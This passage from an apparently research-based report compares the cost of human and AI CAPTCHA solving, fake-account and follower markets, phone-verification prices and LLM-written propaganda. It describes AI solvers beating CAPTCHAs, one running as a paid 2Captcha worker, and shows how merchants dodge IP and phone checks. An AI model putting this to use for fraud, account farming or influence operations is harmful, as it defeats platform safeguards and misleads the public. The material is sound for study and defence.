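A solver could still reach 67 million uses if it kept working long enough, but solvers rarely did, because a website can change its puzzle much more easily than an attacker can write a new solver. A news report about the reCAPTCHA program appeared on December 15, 2009. By January 24, 2010, reCAPTCHA had changed its puzzles, and nobody updated the program to match. To break even in those 40 days, the program would have needed to produce 500,000 correct solutions a day for one kind of puzzle, about half of what the whole industry could deliver.

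Low accuracy also made the software easier to notice. Many forums blocked an IP address after five to seven failed attempts. A widely used solver would also lower a site's overall success rate, which could prompt a careful site to change the puzzle. Some sites already had a replacement ready. Mr. E had tried automated solvers, but found that they stopped working too quickly and called the effort "a big waste of time".

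A new kind of puzzle could make a software solver worthless, but it raised the price of human labor only for a while, because workers could switch to it without new investment, though not instantly. The researchers made a version of Asirra, a puzzle in which people pick out the cats from a set of cat and dog photographs. ImageToText's workers, who had not been told to expect it, solved 40% on average over 12 days and improved during that time. DeCaptcher began selling Asirra solutions five weeks after Microsoft first used the puzzle on one of its sites. It charged $4 per 1,000, double its usual price, and got 46.5% right, with a median response time of 39 seconds. At that accuracy, a customer who paid for every reply would have spent $8.60 per 1,000 correct ones.

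### Software overtakes the cheaper services

By the end of the 2010s, the most common puzzles asked people to pick out pictures of buses, crosswalks or traffic lights. Hossen, Tu and colleagues (2021) tested their own software on such puzzles on live websites in *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2*. It solved 656 of 788 puzzles (83%), taking 20 seconds on average. They also bought 500 solutions from each of five services that advertised human solvers. Three of the services were more accurate than the software and two were less. The fastest service took 73 seconds on average and the slowest took 131.

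Speed comparisons like this go out of date quickly. In *How Secure is Your Website?*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested five services, including four of the same ones, and found that they typically took 20 to 40 seconds to solve picture puzzles. On that evidence, the software was at most twice as fast as the workers, rather than three or four times as fast.

Jin and colleagues also surveyed the services' prices. Four services advertised that people did all the solving, and the fifth, CapSolver, advertised that AI did. The table lists their prices for reCAPTCHA picture puzzles alongside the earlier test.

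| | Solved, 2021 test | Average time, 2021 test | Price per 1,000, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2Captcha | 98.2% | 73 s | $1.00–2.99 |
| Anti-Captcha | 92.4% | 84 s | $0.95–2.00 |
| DeathByCaptcha | 96.2% | 78 s | $2.89 |
| BestCaptchaSolver | 67.2% | 93 s | $2.00 |
| Imagetyperz | 73.0% | 131 s | – |
| CapSolver (AI) | – | – | $0.80 |
| Hossen and colleagues' software | 83.3% | 20 s | – |

If customers pay for failures and the 2021 success rates still held in 2023, DeathByCaptcha and BestCaptchaSolver both cost about $3 per 1,000 correct solutions, although DeathByCaptcha looks much more expensive.

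CapSolver was the cheapest of the five for every kind of puzzle in the survey. It charged $0.40 per 1,000 for distorted text, compared with $0.60–1.39 for the human services. For puzzles from the providers hCaptcha and GeeTest, it charged $0.60, compared with $1.79–2.99. For FunCaptcha, a family of harder puzzles that test reasoning and spatial imagination, it charged $2, compared with $2.50–3.99. CapSolver was the fastest on most puzzles and solved more than 80% of most kinds. At an 80% success rate, its reCAPTCHA price works out to $1 per 1,000 correct solutions, compared with $2.22 for a human service that charges $2 per 1,000 and gets 90% right.

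Services that used human solvers had little room to cut prices. 2Captcha paid workers $0.26 per 1,000 correct text puzzles, about half what the lowest-paid solvers earned in 2010, and $1 per 1,000 picture puzzles. CapSolver sold reCAPTCHA solutions for less than 2Captcha paid its workers to produce them.

CapSolver, 2Captcha and DeathByCaptcha all failed every attempt at FunCaptcha on the sign-up page for Microsoft's Outlook email. Jin and colleagues tested each combination of service and puzzle for only a day, and they tested reCAPTCHA, hCaptcha and GeeTest on demonstration pages, so success rates on a well-defended site might have been lower.

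Since 2010, software had become more accurate, and some popular puzzles had stayed in place for much longer. Hossen and colleagues told Google about their solver in August 2019, and it still worked in March 2020. If a service had spent $10,000 on a similar solver to replace workers who earned $1 per 1,000 solutions, it would have needed 10 million correct solutions to break even, or about 48,000 a day over those seven months. That is a tenth of the daily volume that the reCAPTCHA program needed in 2010. An individual attacker doesn't need even that volume, because a service like CapSolver can spread the cost of its software over all its customers.

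The cost of running Hossen and colleagues' system, which they put at virtually nothing, is less clearly negligible when a human solution costs a fifth of a cent. Their software needed about 6.5 seconds of computing per picture. If a suitable graphics card rents for 40 cents an hour (an assumed price) and each puzzle has one picture, computing costs about 87 cents per 1,000 correct solutions. Most human solvers charge more than that, but not a hundred times more.

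### General AI models cost more than people

Chatbots that accept pictures can solve many puzzles without special training. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven configurations of such models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 378 puzzles of 18 types. With instructions tailored to each type, the average solve rate at the first attempt was 43%, and GPT-5 did best with 61%.

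Wang and colleagues classed 11 CAPTCHA types as broken because the models' average success rate on them was above 40%. One type was borderline. The average stayed below 20% on the six hard types, which included clicking icons in a set order and adding up the dots on dice. GPT-5 cost less than 10 cents per success on the broken types, including failed attempts, and ten to a hundred times as much on the hard types. Wang and colleagues conclude that models can solve the easier types cheaply, and in the abstract they describe the cost as "human-like".

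Ten cents per CAPTCHA is $100 per 1,000. Wang and colleagues took their human costs from earlier studies and public market data, and ran no new tests with people. The human services in Jin and colleagues' survey charged between $0.60 and $3.99 per 1,000. *COGNITION* charts the cost of each CAPTCHA type without listing the figures, but the ranges allow a rough comparison with the nearest commercial puzzles.

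| Puzzle | GPT-5, per 1,000 correct | Human services in 2023, per 1,000 | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking pictures of an object (like reCAPTCHA) | Less than $100 | $0.95–2.99 | People, very probably |
| Swapping symbols to complete a line (like GeeTest) | Less than $100 | $1.79–2.99 | People, very probably |
| Clicking icons in order (like GeeTest) | 10–100 times the easy types | $1.79–2.99 | People |
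| Adding up dice (nearest to FunCaptcha) | No success at first attempt | $2.50–3.99 | People |

The solutions probably cost more than $3 per 1,000, although "less than $100" could include a price below $2. GPT-5 output cost one cent per 1,000 tokens, so at $3 per 1,000 solutions, each solution could use at most 300 output tokens, even without counting image input or failed attempts. The CAPTCHA types that were broken took tens of seconds each, and a reasoning model usually produces far more than 300 tokens in that time.

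Smaller models could change the answer. For a hypothetical puzzle with 1,000 tokens of input and a 100-token answer, 1,000 attempts at the prices Wang and colleagues list would cost $2.25 with GPT-5, 55 cents with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 31 cents with the open model Qwen3-VL. If Qwen solved 40% of the puzzles, 1,000 correct solutions would cost about 77 cents, slightly less than CapSolver charges. The claim that AI can solve the easier puzzles economically may well be true for some models, but GPT-5's 10 cents is poor evidence for it.

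In *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2025) built Halligan, a solver that uses a general AI model and needs no adjustment for new kinds of puzzle. It solved 60.7% of 2,600 puzzles of 26 types. The researchers then ran it for 30 days as an ordinary worker on 2Captcha, one of the solving services, where it solved an average of 70.6% of the unfamiliar puzzles it received.

Salman and Bicakci (2026), in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, report that Halligan, a model-based solver, costs $2.40 per 100 solutions, or $24 per 1,000, and takes a median of 21.8 seconds. *Robot Visions* (2026) gives the same 2.4 cents as the cost per challenge. If that figure covers each attempt, whether or not it succeeds, 1,000 correct solutions cost about $40. Either way, a human service is roughly 8 to 40 times cheaper. Salman and Bicakci list another model-based solver, Oedipus, at $3–13 per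 100, and it takes more than 100 seconds per puzzle.

Halligan would have lost money working for 2Captcha. A sample task on the *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* project page shows a pay rate of 0.001, presumably in dollars, which matches the $1 per 1,000 that Jin and colleagues reported. Halligan answered 70.6% of tasks correctly, so for every 1,000 tasks it would have earned about 71 cents, while the model would have cost at least $17.

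### Small models on the attacker's own computer

The economics change when attackers don't have to pay for each answer. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) reports on small open models that researchers trained to operate a screen. Averaged over Halligan's 26 puzzle types, these models slightly outperformed Halligan and usually needed fewer steps and less time. *Robot Visions* examines free models that an attacker can run locally against reCAPTCHA without any training, and concludes that the attack now requires almost no skill.

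Salman and Bicakci built a solver, also free of fees, from a fast picture detector and a slower open model. It reached 85.4% accuracy, though this seems to refer to individual test images, and a typical puzzle contains nine. The slower model needs about a quarter of a second per image, or about two seconds per puzzle. On the same assumed graphics card at 40 cents an hour, 1,000 attempts would cost about 23 cents. Even if half of them failed, 1,000 correct solutions would cost about 45 cents, less than half the lowest price for human reCAPTCHA solving in 2023. These estimates leave out the programmer's time and the internet connections.

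Their study is also relevant to the 2010 argument that changing the puzzles defeats software. In one test, an operator's changes to its pictures reduced the detector's accuracy to zero. The slower model could still read the pictures, so the system retrained the detector on that model's answers, without human labeling. In a simulated year with new alterations every month, the solver recovered every time. It also learned new kinds of object, typically after one or two puzzles that contained them.

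If a solver that retrains itself works outside a simulation, attackers would no longer have to pay the set-up cost again each time the CAPTCHA changes. In the 2010 calculation, an attacker had to recover $10,000 before the next redesign. With this solver, the attacker would only have to recover the cost of some computing time. However, the simulated operator changed only the pictures, and a real operator can switch to a different kind of puzzle.

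Such a replacement can still work. Wang and colleagues redesigned an animal puzzle that GPT-5 had solved more than 95% of the time. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never solved the new version, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved it 23% of the time. hCaptcha, which sells such puzzles, says it does this continuously and quickly discards or updates any puzzle that software starts to solve more often.

Neither of these is quite as reassuring as it sounds. Newer models have replaced all the ones tested, so some of the hard puzzles may no longer be hard. Wang and colleagues also did not test the redesigned puzzle on people, though they expect people to find it natural. If people can solve it easily, so can hired workers, and the redesign only sends attackers back to paying for human solving at a few dollars per 1,000 puzzles. Similarly, Jin and colleagues found that changing hCaptcha's difficulty setting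 made little difference to the services' speed or success.

### How human are the human services?

Prices have barely changed since the 2023 survey. The security company Castle, in *how we detected a captcha solver in the wild*, quotes $0.80 per 1,000 reCAPTCHA puzzles at CapSolver and about $1.00–2.80 at 2Captcha, depending on the puzzle. It is unclear whether the 2Captcha price is for human labor.

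Wang and colleagues state that commercial services have begun to combine AI models with workers. They cite the websites of 2Captcha, DeCaptcher and CaptchaCoder, the last of which describes itself as a hybrid of people and text-recognition software. This shows that some automation is in use, but text recognition is an old technology, and a company's website does not show what share of the puzzles each method handles.

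The independent evidence on whether these services use people or software is indirect. In 2010 Antigate returned some correct answers within a few seconds, too quickly for its usual workers, and Motoyama and colleagues could not explain why. In 2023 2Captcha, DeathByCaptcha and BestCaptchaSolver did surprisingly badly on one kind of text puzzle that CapSolver solved more than 90% of the time. Jin and colleagues suspected that the three services, which advertised human solvers, were using software that failed on that puzzle. They thought Anti-Captcha did rely on people, because its replies were slow and irregular but usually right. Its number of workers also dropped between 18:00 and midnight UTC, when much of Southeast Asia is asleep.

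Workers can also automate the job. 2Captcha lets anyone join, and Halligan's month there shows that an AI system can keep a worker account running. Nobody would have done this for profit when it cost $24 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs, but at 45 cents, a worker paid $1 per 1,000 could make money, and the service might never know.

Prices for "human" CAPTCHA solving from 2010 reflect human labor fairly well, while prices from 2023 onward may reflect a mix of human and AI work. Comparing an AI agent's cost with 2Captcha's current price would still show what an attacker saves by switching. It would not isolate AI's contribution, because the current price may already reflect some of it.

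### What a cheaper solution is worth

Suppose an attacker switches from a human service that charges $2 per 1,000 puzzles to a solver that costs nothing. The attacker saves a fifth of a cent per puzzle, which is less than 1% of the price of a phone-verified account that sells for 30 cents. CAPTCHA solving was never much of an obstacle for accounts of that value, so automating it changes little.

The price of solving CAPTCHAs matters more when each account earns very little. Motoyama and colleagues illustrate this with pharmaceutical spam, using an earlier estimate that each message brought in about $0.00001. At $1 per 1,000 puzzles, a new email account has to send 100 messages to cover the cost of its CAPTCHA, so an email provider that closes spam accounts after 50 messages would make the business unprofitable. At 45 cents per 1,000, the account breaks even after 45 messages, and the same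 provider would close it slightly too late. The revenue figure comes from a single study of spam sent by another route, so the exact break-even point is unreliable, but a lower solving price always reduces it.

Automation may be worth a higher price per puzzle to someone who needs thousands of solutions within a few minutes. Antigate's 41 solutions a second would be enough for most frauds, but that capacity depended on hundreds of people being awake, and other services charged more or turned customers away when demand rose. An attacker with software can add computers at any hour.

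Websites back up CAPTCHAs with other defenses, such as codes sent by text message and limits on sign-ups from one address. These cost more to run and annoy real customers, so sites prefer to hold them back until an account or address looks suspicious. Motoyama and colleagues argue that as solving gets cheaper, a site has to use these defenses more aggressively to keep fraud at the same level. The site then spends more and annoys more legitimate users, even if the attackers earn no more than before.

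## Fake accounts, followers and other freelance abuse work

Solving the CAPTCHA is one of the cheapest steps in making a fake account. The maker also needs a phone number that can receive a code, an IP address that the platform has not blocked, and replacements for accounts that the platform later bans. An AI agent could handle the sign-up, but it would not make phone numbers cheaper. How much it saves therefore depends on how much of an account's price goes to sign-up labor.

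### Hiring on Freelancer.com

On Freelancer.com, buyers post jobs and workers bid for them. Motoyama and colleagues collected 842,199 jobs posted there between February 2004 and April 2011 and read a random sample of 2,000. They judged 29.2% of the sample abusive and 65.4% legitimate, and could not classify the rest. In the largest group of abusive jobs, almost a tenth of the sample, buyers wanted articles meant to raise a website's search ranking.

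Most of the prices below come from bids on jobs that the researchers advertised themselves.

| Job | Price in 2011 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 Hotmail accounts | $7 |
| 1,000 Gmail accounts | $70 |
| 1,000 phone-verified Gmail accounts | $300 |
| One phone-verified Craigslist account | $4.25 |
| 1,000 Facebook friends | $26 |
| 1,000 Twitter followers | $20 |
| One advert posted on Craigslist | $0.60 |
| One 500-word article | $3 |

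The phone check made a Gmail account about four times as expensive. Craigslist, a classified ads site, had begun requiring phone checks in 2008, and its accounts cost far more than any others in the table.

Buyers did not reliably get what they ordered. Motoyama and colleagues bought a batch of several thousand email accounts from each of eight workers. In five batches, at least 95% of the accounts worked, and in two about 77% did. The eighth worker had an average rating of 9.6 out of 10 from earlier customers, but filled an order for 5,000 accounts by repeating the same 508, of which only 15.7% worked. A buyer who paid in full would have received about 80 usable accounts, each at more than 60 times the agreed price.

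Followers were worse. Ten workers each took an order for 1,000 followers for a cosmetics page, preferably from the US, Canada or the UK. Nine delivered the full number, but only one seems to have supplied real people. The others mostly used fake accounts, many of which already followed more than 1,000 pages. For some pairs of workers, up to half of the accounts they delivered were the same, so they probably drew on a common pool.

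The articles were better. Ten workers wrote six each about skin care, and the text was readable and on topic. Each article had to be 400 words long, repeat certain keywords and pass a plagiarism check. Between 25 and 27 of the 60 failed at least one of these requirements; the published counts don't show how many articles failed more than one. At $3 an article, with no refunds, a usable one would cost between $5.14 and $5.45. But nearly all the failures involved missing keywords, which a buyer could add in a minute.

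As a demonstration, the researchers had a freelancer rewrite the conclusion of their paper and published the result. They had warned of attackers with "a versatile and inexpensive labor force", which the freelancer changed to "a workforce of virtually unlimited knowledge".

Software already did some of this work. In 2010 the researchers bought 500 email accounts from a seller who was also active on Freelancer.com. The seller had created them an average of 2.8 seconds apart, most likely with a program. The seller also hired freelancers to make other kinds of email account for $10–20 per 1,000, while charging $200 per 1,000 on a retail site. *Understanding the Role of Outsourced Labor in Web Service Abuse* (Motoyama, 2011) illustrates a mixed arrangement, in which a program signs up for Gmail and buys only the CAPTCHA answer.

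### Crowdturfing campaigns in China

Crowdturfing tasks are much smaller than these freelance jobs. *Serf and Turf* examines the two largest crowdturfing sites in China, Zhubajie and Sandaha, which act as middlemen and keep 20% of the money. Customers could also use private chat groups, which were harder for the police to find but didn't guarantee that anyone would do the work or get paid. The researchers found 14 such groups, with only about 2,000 members in total.

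By September 2011, customers had posted about 76,000 campaigns on Zhubajie, containing 17.4 million tasks, and had spent around $3 million. The average campaign on a microblog (a site like Twitter) cost $12. Most accepted posts earned the worker 11 cents. About 70% of workers made less than a dollar in total, while the top 5% took 80% of the money. Three quarters of the campaigns got their first submission within a day, but 64% of all tasks never got a submission.

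The researchers then ran nine advertising campaigns of their own, with a budget of $15 each. Workers advertised an iPhone dealer, a holiday in the Maldives and a car company's raffle, and the researchers counted how many people clicked on the links. Adding up the three campaigns on each network gives:

| Network | Budget | Posts submitted | Clicks | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQ (chat groups) | $45 | 290 | 509 | 9 cents |
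| Weibo (microblog) | $45 | 286 | 279 | 16 cents |
| Discussion forums | $45 | 318 | 46 | 98 cents |

An ordinary display advert cost about one cent per click at the time. The crowd cost more, at 9 cents per click for the iPhone campaigns and 21 cents for the Maldives campaigns (the paper prints these two figures the wrong way round), but it could still be profitable. On the day the Maldives campaign started, the travel site sold 11 trips, at $1,542 each, to two customers. It had sold four in the previous month and sold none in the following one. The researchers think their campaign was probably responsible, but two customers are weak evidence.

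Workers finished small jobs quickly. On Weibo and the forums, more than 80% of submissions arrived within an hour. But when the researchers posted a tenth campaign with 300 tasks and allowed each worker account only one, they received 191 submissions on the first day and 13 more over the next three. They concluded that Zhubajie had only about 200 active Weibo workers. A customer who wanted a thousand different people could not have hired them there at that price. AI agents would remove this limit on throughput if the customer could get a thousand accounts for them.

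### Buying accounts from a merchant

A buyer who doesn't want to manage workers can buy finished accounts. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought about 120,000 Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The median price was 4 cents per account. Merchants filled 70% of orders within a day and 90% within three days. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost an average of $47 per 1,000, compared with $30 for those without.

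Eight of the merchants tried to sell the researchers duplicate accounts, and one tried to sell the same 1,000 accounts three times. Someone else logged in to 10% of the accounts after the sale, and merchants resold 6% to other customers.

Twitter demanded a CAPTCHA when several sign-ups came from one internet address. Merchants avoided this by spreading their sign-ups over thousands of addresses, apparently those of hacked computers. The researchers estimated the size of each merchant's pool with a method that ecologists use to count animals. They took the accounts a merchant had registered in one day, split them into an earlier and a later half, and checked how many addresses appeared in both. The fewer the repeats, the larger the pool:

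pool size ≈ (addresses in first half + 1) × (addresses in second half + 1) ÷ (addresses in both + 1) − 1

If each half contained 250 addresses and only two appeared in both, the estimated pool would be about 21,000. The largest real estimate was 21,798, plus or minus 4,783.

*Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, 2014) is a similar study of phone-verified Google accounts, which cost $85–500 per 1,000. The researchers first bought 2,217 accounts from seven merchants. All of them worked on delivery, but Google had disabled 68% within a month.

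For a while, the merchants could get phone numbers almost free. Solving one CAPTCHA got them a number from a free internet phone service. They could use it to claim five Google Voice forwarding numbers, each of which could verify five Google accounts, for a total of 25 accounts per CAPTCHA. The price of accounts fell by 30–40%, then rose again when Google restricted internet phone numbers. Labor costs hardly changed in the meantime, which is good evidence that the cost of phone numbers, rather than labor, set the price of accounts.

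### Prices since then

Software undercut human labor in supplying followers long before current AI. Farooqi, Ikram and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Seller-Driven Black-Hat Marketplaces*, found 1,000 Instagram followers on sale for $2 and a million Twitter followers for $849. At the Twitter price, someone working by hand would have to add almost 1,200 followers an hour to bring in a dollar an hour.

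People still did such work, at much higher prices. *Bad Job*, a study by US Federal Trade Commission staff Yeung, Salsburg and Calandrino, tracked three small task sites for a month in 2020. Tasks that involved adding a friend or follower paid 13 cents on average, and work on reviews paid 46 cents. Creating an account and handing it over paid 80 cents and took 12 minutes by the employers' estimates. Across all tasks completed that month, pay came to about $1.05 an hour.

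The best current source on phone checks is the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, introduced. It tracks the daily price of text-message verification for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The buyer of a verification gets the use of a phone number just long enough to receive one code. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these averages for the year to July 2025:

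| Country | Price per verification | Platform | Price per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. Demand also affects prices. In the 30 days before national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, where other users can see which country a number comes from. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. The Russian price is out of date because vendors suspended Russian verifications in September 2025, after a new law banned registering accounts for others.

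These are asking prices. COTSI's *Methodology* explains that each average gives more weight to vendors with more verifications in stock, so a large supply that nobody buys can pull it up or down. Verifications can also fail. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's worked more than 90% of the time. Much of the difference came from physical SIM cards, which platforms find harder to distinguish from those of ordinary customers. If buyers pay for failed attempts, the first provider is cheaper per working verification only if it charges less than a quarter of the second's price.

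*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a report for a NATO-affiliated research center in Riga, gives prices for whole accounts. In autumn 2025 the researchers also bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers, identified about 30,000 accounts that delivered them, and checked five weeks later how many the platforms had removed. The last column is the price divided by the share of accounts that had not been removed.

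| Platform | Price per account (euro cents) | Removed after five weeks | Price per surviving account (euro cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 1.0 |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 7.2 |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 7.5 |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 14.1 |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 14.9 |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 25.8 |
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 1,788 |

A fake account on X costs less than a fifth as much as one on TikTok, but after accounting for removals, the two cost about the same. The last column is only a rough guide, because the accounts the platforms removed were not the ones whose prices the researchers collected. Customers also don't always lose what they bought when a platform removes fake accounts. VKontakte, a Russian social network, removed almost all the fake accounts, but about 70% of the fake activity, such as likes, was still in place after four weeks.

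The cheapest accounts cost far less than an average phone verification. An Instagram account cost under one euro cent, while an Instagram verification costs ten US cents in the Cambridge index. Sellers may be confirming accounts by email, reusing phone numbers or buying codes in the cheapest countries.

### If the labor were free

The 2014 study of Google accounts lists a separate price for each input. Human CAPTCHA solving cost 70 cents per 1,000. A text-message code cost about 20 cents. A merchant could rent at least 15,000 internet addresses for $250 a month.

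Suppose a merchant uses each address for one account a month and buys a new code every time. Software fills in the forms, so the CAPTCHA worker is the only paid labor. An account counts as usable if it survives for a month, and 32% of accounts did.

| Cost per 1,000 accounts | Paid labor | Free labor |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | $0.70 | $0.00 |
| Phone codes | $200.00 | $200.00 |
| Internet addresses | $16.70 | $16.70 |
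| Cost of making 1,000 accounts | $217.40 | $216.70 |
| Expected loss to bans | $461.90 | $460.40 |
| Cost of 1,000 surviving accounts | $679.30 | $677.10 |

If labor were free, the total would fall by $2.20, or 0.3%. The loss to bans is the cost of making enough extra accounts for 1,000 to survive. A spammer who needs each account only for an afternoon can ignore most of that loss, but labor would still be 0.3% of the remaining total.

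Labor's share of the cost depends on how the merchant gets the phone numbers. SIM cards cost as little as $140 per 1,000 in 2014, and if each one verifies five accounts, the phone cost falls to $28 per 1,000 accounts. Labor then makes up 1.5% of the cost.

The saving from AI also depends on how much of the job people do. If a worker takes three minutes to create an account by hand (an assumed time) and earns the 2020 task-site wage of $1.05 an hour, labor costs $52.50 per 1,000 accounts, about a fifth of the total. Automating that work would save some money, but merchants were already automating it with ordinary software in 2010. Someone who compared a new AI agent with workers typing into sign-up forms would credit the agent with a saving that merchants had already made.

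At 2025 prices, CAPTCHA solving is still a small part of the cost of a fake account, except when the account is cheap because the seller avoided the phone cost. On Instagram, where automated sign-up usually requires a CAPTCHA, solving one at $1–3 per 1,000 could make up between a tenth and a third of an account's price. Free solving would make a real difference there, though it would save less than a third of a cent per account.

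AI could save a merchant much more by helping accounts survive. If it raised the one-month survival rate in the example from 32% to 50%, 1,000 surviving accounts would cost about $435 instead of $679, a saving around 110 times as large as the one from free labor.

### Are people harder to detect than software?

If platforms detect software more easily than people, replacing workers with software could increase losses from bans and cost more than it saves. Early evidence suggested that people were harder to detect. *Serf and Turf* traced more than 12,000 Weibo accounts that workers had used in campaigns and found that only 2% had become inaccessible, presumably because Weibo had banned them. The workers were hard to tell from ordinary users because they posted about as often and had roughly as many followers as accounts they followed. However, Weibo was only two years old and may not have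 been trying very hard to find them.

Accounts created by software were often detectable because they repeated the same patterns. In the Twitter study, Thomas and colleagues noticed that each merchant's program generated names by a formula, such as a first name followed by a few random letters and digits. They combined these patterns with signs of automated sign-up to find several million suspicious accounts, and Twitter disabled 95% of those it linked to the merchants. Of the accounts the researchers bought immediately afterwards, 90% were already suspended when they arrived. Prices barely changed, so a working account cost about ten times as much as before. A language model could now invent more varied names, but that would not hide the signs of automated sign-up.

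The same study also has evidence against a human advantage. Twitter eventually suspended 57% of the unused accounts that the researchers had bought from sellers on Fiverr, a marketplace for small freelance jobs, but only 5% of those from merchants with their own web stores. At least two of the Fiverr sellers solved CAPTCHAs so reliably that a person was probably doing it. The web stores operated at a larger scale and mostly registered each account from a different internet address, while the freelance sellers reused theirs much more. Having many addresses seems to have protected accounts better than having a person register them.

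Buyers have still paid more for connections made by people. In 2020, a worker earned 13 cents for a social connection, 65 times the price of an Instagram follower in 2015. Yeung and colleagues note that connections made by paid workers may escape detection. The price comparison is crude because many of the tasks included other work, such as sharing a post.

More recently, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues tried creating accounts both by hand and with an automated system. Bluesky accepted the handmade accounts and immediately suspended the automated ones. Facebook blocked both. TikTok and YouTube let the system register accounts without a CAPTCHA, while X and Instagram let it register after a solving service completed their CAPTCHAs. Of the six platforms, only Bluesky showed a clear advantage for handmade accounts at sign-up, and it had removed all of them two months later. The test used only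 four handmade accounts per platform, so chance differences in how one account was treated could change the results.

Platforms have also become better at removing the accounts that sell likes and comments, and the average removal rate rose from about 13% in 2024 to 50.4% in 2025. But these accounts are mostly old-fashioned bots that post in bulk and interact largely with one another. For the same report, the detection company Cyabra compared them with newer accounts that use AI to write replies in several languages, matched to the topic and tone of the post. The newer accounts comment under posts by journalists and influencers, where they mix with real users. In one discussion of Russian drones entering Polish airspace in September 2025, Cyabra classed 22% of 3,622 profiles as fake.

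Cyabra concludes that AI has made fake accounts harder to spot. This is plausible, but Cyabra sells fake-account detection, and its sample includes only accounts it caught. It also gives no detection rate for similar accounts run by people. A fair test would give people and AI agents the same kind of phone numbers and internet addresses for their accounts, then compare how many accounts survived in each group.

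## Writing propaganda posts

A network of fake accounts needs a steady supply of posts. Governments and their contractors have long hired people to write them, and language models can now do the same work. In 2023, Musser compared the cost of using people with the cost of using models for short texts such as tweets and comments.

### What a human-written post costs

Musser took wages and quotas from news reports about Russian operations. In 2014 and 2015 the Internet Research Agency, which ran fake social media accounts, advertised jobs at 40,000 rubles a month, or $2.86 to $9.53 an hour in 2022 dollars. The range is wide because the ruble collapsed in late 2014 and staff may have worked from 160 to 240 hours a month. In 2022 a reporter for the St. Petersburg outlet *Fontanka* got a job offer from Cyber Front Z, an apparently related operation, at $1.41 to $2.78 an hour.

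Cyber Front Z expected workers to write 200 comments per shift, or 20 to 25 an hour. Internet Research Agency staff who ran Twitter accounts had to post only about five or six times an hour. The lowest wage divided by the highest quota gives 6 cents per post, and the highest wage divided by the lowest quota gives $1.91. Musser drew wages and quotas at random from the full ranges and got an expected cost of 44 cents per post.

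That average fits neither operation, because the low wages and the high quota came from the same employer. Matching each wage to its own quota gives two separate ranges:

| Operation | Hourly wage | Posts per hour | Cost per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency, 2014–15 | $2.86–9.53 | 5–6.25 | $0.46–1.91 |
| Cyber Front Z, 2022 | $1.41–2.78 | 20–25 | $0.06–0.14 |

The jobs were different too, since running a convincing Twitter persona takes more work than leaving comments under other people's posts. The 2022 figures are probably the better baseline for bulk comments, and AI could save much less money against that baseline.

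Musser assumed that a model would use 40 tokens per post. Each post would then cost 0.06 to 0.24 cents at the 2023 prices of the largest models from OpenAI and Cohere. An operator running an open model on its own computers might pay up to ten times as much, so Musser used an average of about one cent. If nobody checks the output, the model is much cheaper than human writers. An operator who spends $1,000 setting it up recovers the money after about 2,300 posts, assuming that human-written posts cost 44 cents each.

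### When reviewing is cheaper than writing

Musser expected most campaigns to keep a person who reads each draft and approves it, perhaps after a light edit. This arrangement is cheaper than human writing when

(w ÷ (α × L) + c) ÷ p < w ÷ L

Here w is the hourly wage, L is the number of posts a person can write in an hour, and α is how many times faster the person can prompt the model and review a draft than write a post. The model's cost per draft is c, and p is the share of drafts that are usable. The left side is the cost per usable post for a person working with a model, and the right side is the cost per post for a person writing alone.

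Suppose a worker earns $4 an hour and writes 10 posts an hour, so each post costs 40 cents. If reviewing a model's drafts is five times as fast as writing posts, the worker gets through 50 drafts an hour, at 8 cents each. The model adds 1 cent per draft, for a total of 9 cents. If half the drafts are usable, each usable post costs 18 cents, 55% less than a post the worker writes.

In this example, the model saves money if more than 22.5% of its drafts are usable. Musser ran the calculation with 10,000 random combinations of wages, quotas, review speeds and model costs, and found an average threshold of 25%, with a 95% range of 12% to 51%. If 75% of its drafts were usable, a model would cut the cost per post by just over two thirds. Over a campaign of ten million posts, that would save about $3 million (95% range $430,000 to $9.4 million). Musser estimates the maximum saving at around 70%.

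Ten million posts is a lot, but Musser estimates from Twitter's published data that accounts linked to Serbia had posted about 17 million times in total by the end of 2021, as had accounts linked to Saudi Arabia. At Cyber Front Z's rates, using a model would save the same campaign far less. If workers earn $2.10 an hour, write 22.5 comments an hour and review drafts five times as fast as they write, and if 75% of drafts are usable and each costs 1 cent to generate, the model saves about 5.5 cents per comment, or $550,000 in total.

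### Testing the assumptions

The 25% threshold depends almost entirely on how much faster people review than write, and Musser had no data on this from propagandists. The range of 2 to 10 times faster comes from studies of programmers using AI to complete code. In the worked example, a reviewer who is twice as fast needs 52.5% of drafts to be usable, while one who is ten times as fast needs 12.5%. Commenters may be closer to the low end of that range. Someone with a quota of 25 comments an hour has less than two and a half minutes for each, and part of that time goes to finding a post to answer, which a model that only writes the text doesn't help with.

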